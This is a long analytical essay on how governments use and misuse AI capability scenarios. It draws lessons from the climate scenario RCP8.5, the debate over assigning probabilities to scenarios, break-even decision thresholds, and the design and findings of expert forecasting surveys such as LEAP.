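A severe scenario can be worth studying even if it is very unlikely. Sarofim and colleagues give three uses for a forcing of 8.5. Researchers studying how damage rises with temperature need simulations of a very warm world, because some methods cannot estimate anything beyond the warmest case they include. A simulation of 2100 under high forcing can also stand in for a later date, when such a climate is more likely. Finally, some outcomes are so harmful that governments should consider them despite the low odds.

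How unlikely a scenario can be and still be worth considering depends on the decision. Sarofim and colleagues point out that few people carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is below 10%, while experts have recommended keeping the risk of a large, early release of radiation from a nuclear plant to one in a million per year. For general climate analysis they choose a threshold of 1%, and accept that others may choose differently. At that threshold, a forcing of 8.5 W/m² is too unlikely to matter in 2100 but well worth considering for 2150.

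A stress test turns into an expectation when someone uses its result as though the scenario were certain. Suppose a ministry is planning retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. In its fast scenario 400,000 people lose their jobs, and in its slow one 50,000 do. If officials think the fast scenario has a 20% chance, the average is 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = 120,000. They could sensibly design a programme that can expand to 400,000 places, but if they hire trainers for 400,000 people straight away, they are budgeting as though the fast scenario were certain. If another ministry then copies the 400,000 into its own forecast of benefit payments, the forecast's users may never learn that the figure came from a stress test.

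### The British health department's selection

The Department of Health and Social Care used the British AI scenarios to find weaknesses in its strategies and identify actions that would work in several futures. It kept only the three high-capability scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) because, according to the Government Office for Science, its question was how the UK would use advanced AI, "not whether advanced AI will exist".

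Assuming high AI capability in every scenario is a reasonable way to narrow a study. If officials want to know whether Britain should build its own medical AI or buy it from abroad, a scenario with little AI worth buying will not help them much. Holding capability constant also makes the effects of other factors easier to see. The department varied access to AI, security, adoption and international cooperation, and compared the effects on patients, staff and the social care system.

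It also extended each scenario further into the future to test the system under "more extreme but still plausible conditions". It then asked clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

The stated reason is also ambiguous. "Not whether advanced AI will exist" can mean that the study sets the question aside, or that the answer is already known. "Business as usual" was ambiguous in much the same way, and readers who took it in the second sense treated RCP8.5 as a forecast.

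The three scenarios test some plans harder than others. They are a hard test for a plan to regulate medical AI, because powerful systems would be in use and more could go wrong. But high capability is the favourable case for a budget based on AI saving staff time. Slow Burn would be the stress test for that budget, because hospitals adopt little AI in it and the savings might never come. Suppose a health service trained fewer specialists because AI could do part of their work in all three of the department's scenarios. The policy would look robust, but it could leave hospitals short of doctors if AI progress slowed. The department did not propose this, but the three scenarios it chose could not have revealed the problem.

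The Government Office for Science presents the study as an example for other departments. In the same document, it advises officials to test their policies against all five scenarios. It also suggests an exercise in which officials pick a trend they expect to continue and ask what would happen if it stopped. A team that starts by assuming high capability could use this exercise to add back a slow-progress scenario without repeating the whole study.

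Planners elsewhere in the health system have made something closer to the opposite assumption. UCLPartners, a London health partnership, finds in *Implication of AI on the NHS Workforce* (2026) that workforce planning has not yet adapted to the rapid pace of AI adoption. Leaving AI out of a staffing plan amounts to assuming that it will change little, even if nobody chose that scenario. UCLPartners also finds that AI is shifting work towards oversight instead of reducing it. This finding describes the NHS in 2026 and does not rule out large savings by 2030, but it is a good reason for the department to include a scenario in which savings are small.

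Google DeepMind's safety plan also assumes continued fast progress, but the reasons for that assumption are little help in estimating how many nurses or teachers a country will need.

The department's study already involves the first three steps: a set of scenarios without probabilities, the word "baseline" and a selection from the set. The next step would come if, for example, a hospital cited the study in a business case as evidence that AI will match most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. Such a citation could easily leave out the cautions that came with the original scenarios. The first edition of the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* warned that parts might soon become dated and that the scenarios, as presented, might not suit every policy question.

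### How far the climate comparison holds

The two cases differ most obviously in the direction of the error. Emissions fell below the RCP8.5 path, while AI has progressed faster than both the long-run trend in time horizons and the slowest scenarios in the OECD set and the first British set. An analyst who discounts fast AI scenarios because RCP8.5 was too high is relying on climate evidence that points the opposite way from the evidence on AI.

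But RCP8.5 also shows the risk of trusting a fast scenario because it fits recent data. In 2012, emissions were still close to its path, and the previous decade of growth in coal use made the rest of the path look realistic. AI progress in 2026 matches the fastest trajectories, but it could also diverge from them, for instance if investment fell. The risk is smaller for short forecasts. RCP8.5 had to hold for 89 years, whereas the AI scenarios of 2026 run for only four, so planners will soon know how they turned out. The risk grows when someone extends an AI scenario into the 2040s, as others might do after seeing the health department's longer trajectories.

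In both climate and AI scenarios, the outcome can be more likely than the path that leads to it. The emissions assumed in RCP8.5 were much less likely than the forcing they produced, which was itself unlikely. AI could likewise reach the capability level of a high-compute scenario through better algorithms, as Anthropic's 2026 models suggest. If a scenario assumes more chips than factories can make, analysts have reason to doubt its figures for compute and electricity demand, but AI may still become as capable as the scenario projects.

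Policy also complicates the comparison. Current emissions differ from RCP8.5 partly because governments and companies acted to reduce them. The British AI scenarios exclude UK government action, so the future may differ from them partly because officials used them well. If governments prevent Take-Off by slowing AI development, that would not show they were wrong to prepare for it.

### Planning around comfortable futures

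Sarma and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, that planners will anchor on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". They want agencies to include very fast AI progress among the contingencies they prepare for. They think planning for a difficult scenario often produces tools that are also useful in easier ones.

Expert forecasts can change quickly. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. An agency that had adopted 2060 as a prudent planning date would have lost more than a third of its remaining time within a year. Neither event has happened, so these shifts do not prove that the earlier medians were wrong, but forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power also moved earlier.

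A default that assumes little change is harder to notice than an extreme one. The high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 attracted critics because its figures were startling and thousands of papers used it by name. A workforce plan or tax forecast that assumes AI will stay roughly as it is may never mention AI, so critics have no named scenario to dispute.

The claim that tools for hard scenarios also serve in easier ones holds for only some measures. If AI progress slows, a hospital will still benefit from having improved its defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, but not from having dismissed its administrative staff in expectation of capable AI agents. Sarma and colleagues themselves make a similar distinction. They want safety measures to follow what AI systems can do, but think changes to workforce policy can wait for visible effects such as job losses. That approach lets an agency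 prepare for fast progress without making it the default for every budget.

They also recommend deciding in advance which events should force a reassessment. One of their examples is an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own, which would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. Planners can set similar conditions for a fast default, such as two years without a meaningful rise in time horizons. RCP8.5 had no such condition, and researchers were still publishing about 15 papers a day that used it a decade after emissions had diverged from it.

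## The dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

Readers could mistake RCP8.5 for a forecast partly because its designers had not given it a probability. Climate researchers had argued ten years earlier over whether to leave scenarios without probabilities, and the same arguments now appear in work on AI.

Whether scenarios are given probabilities can affect practical decisions, such as how high to build a dyke. Venmans and Carr (2022), in *The unconditional probability distribution of future emissions and temperatures*, point out that a dyke built today will serve for more than 50 years, so its height should depend on how likely each future temperature is overall. A scenario shows only how warm the world becomes if emissions follow a certain path. Suppose the sea has a 40% chance of overtopping a dyke in a high-emissions scenario and a 5% chance in a low one. Without probabilities for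 the two scenarios, an engineer knows only that the overall chance lies between 5% and 40%. If the high scenario has a 10% chance, the overall chance of overtopping is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. If the high scenario has a 50% chance, the overall chance is 22.5%, which may call for a much higher dyke.

### The exchange between Schneider and the scenario developers

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios from six computer models and highlighted six of the scenarios. Carbon emissions in 2100 were about 5 billion tonnes in one of the six and 30 billion in another. The developers called the six "equally sound" but said this did not mean they were equally likely.

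In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, Schneider (2001) replied that fighting global warming required an assessment of how likely it was. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the case that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the established techniques for controlling bias. Schneider wanted probabilities because risk is probability multiplied by consequences, a definition he repeated in *Climate Change* (2006), so a list of possible outcomes is not enough to estimate it. He accepted that any probability for 2100 is subjective, because nobody can observe the future. He wanted experts to estimate the probabilities and policymakers to decide which risks were acceptable.

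Two months after Schneider's article, two of the scenario developers, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in the same journal with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) set out the objection at greater length in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accept probabilities for some physical quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, which researchers can estimate by comparing models with temperature records that go back to 1856. Population, incomes and technology are harder to assign probabilities to, because they influence one another and the forces behind them may change. A distribution fitted to the twentieth century may describe the twenty-first badly, as one fitted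 to the nineteenth would have described the twentieth.

They also worried about how people would use the numbers. A government that trusts a poor estimate may concentrate its money on too few dangers and cope worse with a surprise. If several expert estimates are available, decision-makers will tend to believe the one that suits their existing values and priorities.

Schneider was right that if the scenario developers refused to assign probabilities, other people would. Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, soon put probabilities on the IPCC's warming range of 1.4°C to 5.8°C and found both ends very unlikely. Srikrishnan and colleagues cite that work as an example of treating all the emissions scenarios as equally likely, which the developers had expressly refused to do. Schneider's correct prediction does not answer the other side's objection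 that the experts' own estimates would be unreliable.

### Numbers and stories

*Global-Change Scenarios*, from the US Climate Change Science Program, is the fullest review of the dispute. It finds the case for assigning probabilities strongest when a scenario mainly projects one number, and weakest when it is a complex story with many qualitative parts. The IPCC's emissions scenarios had features of both. Their developers started from storylines, but most users took the emissions figures and ignored the stories, so the developers perhaps should have indicated how likely those figures were.

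This distinction works well for AI. Forecasters can give a probability that the longest 50% time horizon will exceed 100 hours at the end of 2028, and everyone can check the answer. The British scenarios can't be checked this way, because nobody has defined what would count as reaching one. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the underlying point in his slides *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*: an analyst can attach a probability to a region of possible futures but not to a single line through them. Where a scenario's boundaries are vague, the US programme suggests rougher descriptions such as "more likely" and "less likely".

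Demographers and economists routinely publish probabilistic projections of population and growth, although some opponents think nobody can know the odds of social outcomes. Forecasts of technological innovation have a worse record, as the programme concedes. Analysts can widen their ranges when they know little, but a range can become too wide to be useful. For example, a ministry could not plan with a forecast that AI's time horizon in 2030 will be between an hour and a century, even though the forecast would probably be right.

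Another objection is that users should judge likelihood for themselves, particularly in high-stakes public decisions. This is reasonable when a few well-informed users work closely with the scenario writers and can challenge them. It is less reasonable when a government offers the scenarios to every department. A transport ministry official usually knows less about AI progress than the scenario writers do, and has less information to work with if the writers don't share their own judgments of likelihood.

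Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. An AI forecast could similarly attract investment or provoke regulation. The US programme doubted that this effect was strong enough to matter for global emissions, and added that scenarios without probabilities may influence behaviour too. The effect could be stronger in AI, where a few companies and governments make many of the important decisions. A hospital can still treat AI progress as an outside event, but a government deciding whether to restrict large training runs needs probabilities that depend on its own choice.

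### Why detailed stories seem likely

Critics who draw on the psychology of judgment think that leaving out probabilities can narrow the range of futures people consider, though it was meant to widen it. Most people find a story more probable as it gains detail, although each added condition can only make it less probable. If a scenario has five elements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A vivid story also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome, so people may overestimate the probability of the story and underestimate that of the outcome.

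The Take-Off scenario, for example, combines very capable AI, poorly controlled systems, rapid economic growth, widespread job losses and a race in which developers neglect safety. AI could outperform experts at nearly everything without all the other developments happening. A reader who finds the whole scenario far-fetched may wrongly dismiss the possibility of such capable AI.

The arithmetic is less damaging if one underlying cause produces most of the details. An AI race might well lead both to faster progress and to less attention to safety, so the two would be likely to occur together. The US programme adds that scenario developers often specify details loosely. "High growth" covers many growth rates, so a handful of such scenarios might cover most of the futures that matter. Someone still has to judge whether the causes are linked, and often there is no way to test that.

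A study of abrupt climate change shows how the public can misread a scenario written for planners. In 2002 a planning office in the US Defense Department asked consultants to imagine the security consequences of a sudden shift in Atlantic Ocean currents. The consultants described a sharp cooling of Europe by 2020, food shortages and 400 million migrants, but did not estimate how likely any of it was. They acknowledged that they had pushed the limits of what was plausible. After the study came out in 2004, *The Observer* used it to attack US climate policy, and other newspapers suggested that the government had suppressed it. The planning office had wanted a rough worst case and knew it was getting one. The newspapers' readers did not know this, and a stated probability might have helped them understand it.

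Plain forecasts also fail, sometimes by being too low. Morgan's slides show that the US Energy Information Administration repeatedly moved up the year in which it expected China to use more energy than the United States, and China still did so earlier than forecast. Morgan wants forecasters to use such errors to decide how wide their future ranges should be.

### The AI versions of the argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and no theory from which to calculate the risk, as astronomers have physical theory for asteroid strikes. They must therefore rely on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not consider a good enough basis for costly restrictions. A forecaster's record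 on ordinary questions is little help, because it hardly shows whether the forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

Sarma and colleagues' review of AI forecasting gives this argument some support. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. They also warn that someone who forecasts next year's test scores well may be poor at forecasting human-level AI. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, and for superforecasters it is the other way round. Nobody has shown which kind of expertise matters more.

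The argument against assigning probabilities is strongest for extinction and weaker for outcomes that are nearer and easier to measure. Forecasters can predict next year's time horizon, find out how wrong they were and try again. A government that rejects the estimates for extinction must still decide how much to spend on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor partly addressed this problem in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI's effects to spread over decades, and preferred measures that make society more resilient and remain useful if this expectation proves wrong. Such measures reduce the need for a precise probability, but a government that can't afford all of them still has to choose among them.

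The British Government Office for Science makes a more general argument. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it says people cannot resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. But a probability can help people decide what to do even if it does not remove uncertainty. The claim about data also goes too far, since new evidence led the office itself to drop the AI Disappoints scenario. In practice, the office judges the likelihood of single trends and objects only to giving probabilities to whole scenarios. The US programme made a similar distinction, which is easier to defend than a general rule against probabilities.

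Sarma and colleagues would rather have officials use forecasts to structure scenarios than argue over exact probabilities. They suggest concentrating on futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for. They also object that officials who learn from an ordinary forecast that an event has a 20% chance still don't know whether any of their policies would change that chance. A forecaster could help more by estimating the chance under two different policies.

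This advice still requires probabilities but uses them in more useful places. Comparing two policies requires a probability for each, and calling a future "plausible" sets a minimum likelihood. The US programme noted that even a deliberately extreme scenario must seem likely enough, given its severity, to be worth people's time. An agency that can afford to prepare for only three of ten futures will also have to rank them. Severity alone is not an adequate basis for ranking, because it favours whichever catastrophe someone can describe most frighteningly.

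### The probability behind a decision

A decision can imply a probability even if nobody has stated one. Suppose that preparing for a scenario costs C, and that without preparation the scenario would cause a loss L. An agency that prepares pays C whatever happens. One that doesn't prepare loses L if the scenario occurs, so with probability p its average loss is p × L. Preparing is cheaper on average when

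p > C / L

If preparing for a scenario costs one-twentieth of the loss it would avert, the break-even probability is 5%. Officials who accept those figures but decline to prepare are acting as though the scenario had less than a 5% chance. They may not believe that, because they may simply lack the money or expect another agency to do the work.

Real preparation rarely prevents the whole loss, and it often has benefits in other futures. If it prevents a share f of the loss and brings side benefits worth B whatever happens, the break-even probability becomes

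p = (C − B) / (f × L)

The table changes the example accordingly.

| Case | Calculation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection, no side benefits | 1 / 20 | 5% |
| Preparation prevents half the loss | 1 / 10 | 10% |
| Side benefits worth 0.6 | 0.4 / 20 | 2% |
| Half the loss prevented, and side benefits worth 0.6 | 0.4 / 10 | 4% |
| The loss is 5 instead of 20 | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| The loss is 100 instead of 20 | 1 / 100 | 1% |

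If the side benefits cover the cost, preparation pays even when the scenario is impossible. Better defences against cyberattacks may come close to that.

The last two rows are more awkward because people who agree that a scenario has a 10% chance will still disagree about preparing if one of them puts the loss at 5 and another at 100. Better forecasts won't settle disagreements of this kind, which may make up much of the argument over AI policy.

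The formula is also less suited to irreversible harm because it compares average costs. That works for an insurer with thousands of houses, but a country that permanently loses control of its AI systems has no later decisions over which to average the loss. It may reasonably prepare at a probability well below C/L. But if analysts treat the loss as unlimited, the break-even probability falls to zero and the formula supports every precaution, including ones that contradict one another, so it can't help anyone choose. Preparation may also be hard to reverse, for example if a health service closes training programmes because it expects AI to replace the staff. If waiting a year would bring better evidence and do little harm, waiting can be right even if the probability is above the threshold.

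Despite these faults, a threshold is easier to work with than an exact probability. The forecasting experts who gave very rapid AI progress a 20% chance and the superforecasters who gave it 8% could both support a preparation that is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%. If the threshold were 10%, the two groups would give opposite advice, and it would be worth finding out why they disagree.

Schneider's opponents arrived at something similar. Lempert and colleagues reproduce a calculation that starts with a promising climate strategy and works out how likely severe damage and large swings in the climate would have to be before another strategy did better. Policymakers then need only judge whether the probabilities are that high. Lempert and colleagues still prefer to look for policies that work in many futures, and use probabilities to describe the risks that remain. Morgan also recommends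 starting from the decision, since a prediction is unnecessary if no plausible change in it would alter what is decided.

### The British government's two systems

British officials have to work with both approaches. The National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the public National Risk Register, ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, but the government's AI scenarios come without likelihoods. Someone would have to estimate the likelihood of the Take-Off scenario before officials could add it to the assessment.

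The assessment also excludes emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 per year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The time horizon may depend on the type of risk, since the 2023 edition of the public register used two years for malicious attacks and five for accidents and natural hazards.

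That difference matters a great deal for AI because a two-year horizon in December 2026 ends in December 2028, before the year that all five British scenarios describe, while a five-year horizon would include them. A short horizon also gives little warning. A country that needs four years to build a secure backup for its payment system has to start before the danger appears on a two-year list.

The likelihood floor is probably less of an obstacle, because some forecasts put severe AI risks far above it. Still, a single floor for every danger is hard to reconcile with the break-even formula, in which the threshold depends on the size of the loss. If a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, spending £1 million a year to prevent it is worthwhile when the loss would exceed £100 billion. A severe pandemic or a national power grid failure could cost more than that.

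A likelihood score doesn't guarantee good preparation either. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government had planned for a pandemic, but its plans did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

The government has started to add a second layer, the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests whether the state could respond to a crisis and covered 23 capabilities in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues propose a similar assessment for AI that would not assign likelihoods at the start. They compared their crisis scenarios with the five British futures and found that every crisis could occur in at least two of the futures, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. In this small pilot, they rated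 only 13 of 65 capabilities, mostly by their own judgment.

Capability tests would not help the officials who have to enter a likelihood in the risk register. The Government Office for Science could help them without assigning probabilities to its five scenarios. It could publish probabilities for a few measurable developments within the register's time horizon, such as AI systems completing month-long software projects by the end of 2028, and leave the officials to estimate the harm that might follow.

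## Asking experts how likely each scenario is

Officials who need a likelihood for an AI scenario have to rely on people's judgement. *Elicitation* is a structured way of collecting that judgement, with fixed questions, numerical answers and rules that reward honesty. The nine specialists who spoke to the OECD's scenario writers gave only rough expectations. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked hundreds of experts for numerical forecasts in a roughly monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

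### The panel and its three scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first three surveys. A total of 339 experts answered at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

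The institute's lists held about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them took part. Others joined on a colleague's recommendation. Because so few people accepted, those who did may have had unusual views. Employees of top AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for traits nobody measured, such as how interesting someone finds AI forecasts.

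Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The prizes depend on a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. One such rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The lowest score wins. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 30%, but 0.25 by forecasting 10% or 50%.

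The first survey described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. An ability counted only if an AI system could match a human professional's reliability at the same cost or less, but it did not have to be widely used.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Does at least as well as any human freelancer |
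| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves difficult problems | Makes rapid but incremental advances in laboratories, with human assistants | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load a dishwasher in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

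Respondents had to consider which scenario would best match reality. Each person can choose only one, which avoids the overlap between the British scenarios. This format also makes the two outer scenarios very broad. A future in which AI stops improving counts as slow, and one with superintelligence counts as rapid.

On average, the experts gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 14% and the public gave it 26%. The experts' answers for the rapid scenario varied a good deal, with the middle half running from 10% to 30% and about a tenth at 50% or more.

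### What the 23% measured

The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' paper reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that the average expert gave it. The pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that an expected share of votes is not a probability.

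Let p be a forecaster's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and b the share who would choose it if it were not. The forecaster should then expect this share of the panel to choose "rapid":

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

People with very different beliefs about AI can all arrive at 23%, as these invented cases show.

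| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress that gives an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

In the first row, the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, so the share equals the probability. In the third row, the forecaster thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but still expects a fifth of the panel to conclude that it happened.

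Panellists may also have interpreted the question in different ways. It ran to more than three pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later said he had misread it. If most panellists gave their own probability by mistake, the 23% is closer to a true probability than the question's wording suggests, but nobody knows how many did.

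The institute corrected its paper, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It still defended the question, arguing that votes can be counted, while people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario has come true, which would leave a direct question with no agreed answer for scoring forecasters. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that the wording helps separate a stubborn person's own view from what they think other experts will say. titotal replied that one question can't separate the two, because a person who expects a well-informed panel and a person who expects a random vote may give the same number. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and then asking separately how the panel would vote.

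The scoring argument is a good reason to include the question in a long-running study of accuracy, but it doesn't help an analyst who needs a weight for the rapid scenario today. Karger also said that the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, because each is based on several questions. titotal accepted that the criticism did not invalidate the rest of the report.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even that level by 2030 at well under 0.1%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, yet the slow scenario has robots loading dishwashers in 2030. Respondents who saw this scenario described as "slow" may have taken it as the least progress they should expect.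 The paper's summary added to the confusion by describing the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels.

One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" also covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that scenario. Later events suggest that each side was right about different abilities. The slow scenario's claim that AI rarely solves difficult problems was out of date within a year, but its description of household robots was not. A single scenario that covers both mathematics and housework will probably understate progress in one and overstate it in the other.

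Few readers compare a headline figure with the question behind it. LEAP's fifth survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that the institute's blog post about the survey left out important nuance in the full report. Good Judgment supplied the panel's superforecasters and sells their skills, so it has an interest in the survey's answer.

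### Economists' probabilities and conditional forecasts

In a later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used much the same three scenarios and asked respondents how likely each was. They also asked for forecasts of the US economy, both overall and assuming each scenario occurred. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, which has the same title, the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, and they answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

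On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, close to the economists' 61%. We can't tell from the 14% how much the wording of the LEAP question mattered, because the two studies used different samples and ran at different times. It is still the better figure for an analyst who wants to weight the rapid scenario, because the economists were asked the right question.

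Conditional forecasts and scenario probabilities combine into a weighted average, as in the dyke example. If the economists' answers are consistent, that average should equal their overall forecast for growth. Their median forecast was annual growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Let g be average growth in the other two scenarios, which together have an 86% chance. Then

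0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × g = 2.5%

so g is about 2.3%. This is approximate, because it mixes median growth forecasts with an average probability. An analyst who thinks the economists underrate rapid progress can keep their growth forecasts and change the weight. Doubling the chance of the rapid scenario to 28% raises expected growth from 2.5% to about 2.7%, and a 50% chance raises it to 2.9%.

That is a modest change for such a large shift in probability. The economists were much less sure how rapid progress would affect growth. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under that scenario was 1% to 7% a year. Even if the scenario's probability stays at 14%, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises expected growth from about 2.1% to 3.0%.

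Karger and colleagues used a *variance decomposition* to see which kind of disagreement mattered more. This method divides the variance of the answers, a measure of how widely they are spread, among its causes. Suppose four economists all expect 2.3% growth without rapid progress, but disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how it would affect growth. Their overall growth forecasts would be as follows.

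| | 3% growth if progress is rapid | 7% growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of rapid progress | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 30% chance of rapid progress | 2.5% | 3.7% |

In this invented example, disagreement about growth accounts for about 59% of the variance and disagreement about probability for about 27%. The remaining 15%, approximately, comes from the two acting together, since a high chance of rapid progress makes more difference when an expert expects that progress to have a large effect.

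In the real survey, too, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Better scenario probabilities would therefore leave most of the dispute over growth and jobs unresolved.

However, the finding depends on when the scenarios end. They describe AI in 2030, while many of the economic forecasts are for 2050. Two economists could agree that progress will be rapid until 2030 but expect very different systems in 2050. The decomposition would probably count that as a disagreement about economic effects, although it is partly about capability. The rapid scenario is also so broad that one respondent may picture AI that just meets the description while another pictures superintelligence.

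Conditional forecasts can also show how much particular evidence would change people's minds. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, given several hypothetical results from tests of AI's research skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* took its figures on very rapid progress from this pilot. One hypothetical result raised the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of such progress from 8% to 18%. But only 10 superforecasters and 8 AI forecasting experts took part, and in groups this small, one person's change of mind could noticeably move the median.

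### How the panel's forecasts have fared

In LEAP's second survey, in August and September 2025, experts forecast when AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each have a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026.

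The 60% figure looks reasonable, since the median expert thought a solution by 2040 was more likely than not. The shorter-term figures are a harder test, because the experts had given only a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline. Events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, so this alone does not prove that the experts were badly calibrated. They also disagreed widely. For the end of 2027, a quarter of them gave a chance of 3% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more.

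Part of the forecasters' caution concerned the rules for resolving the question. It resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports that someone has found a solution. If humans found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Several forecasters pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. The question requires only a report, not a prize, but a slow review could still make the 2027 question resolve as "no" even if AI had solved the problem in 2026. An analyst who scores the forecasters by the official result could then count the pessimists as right even though they were wrong about AI.

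Many of the optimistic forecasters cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. These forecasters were right about the problem but wrong about which company would solve it. One pessimistic expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems. Others argued that such problems needed new concepts, which the current kind of AI could not supply.

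Forecasts of programming skill also proved too low, and this became clear sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so a single problem was worth almost 7 percentage points. The score is therefore imprecise, but GPT-5.2 still reached within months a level that the median expert had expected to take five years.

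LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, covered METR's time horizons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. That is roughly its long-run pace, doubling about every seven months. But on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth the experts expected by December had already happened.

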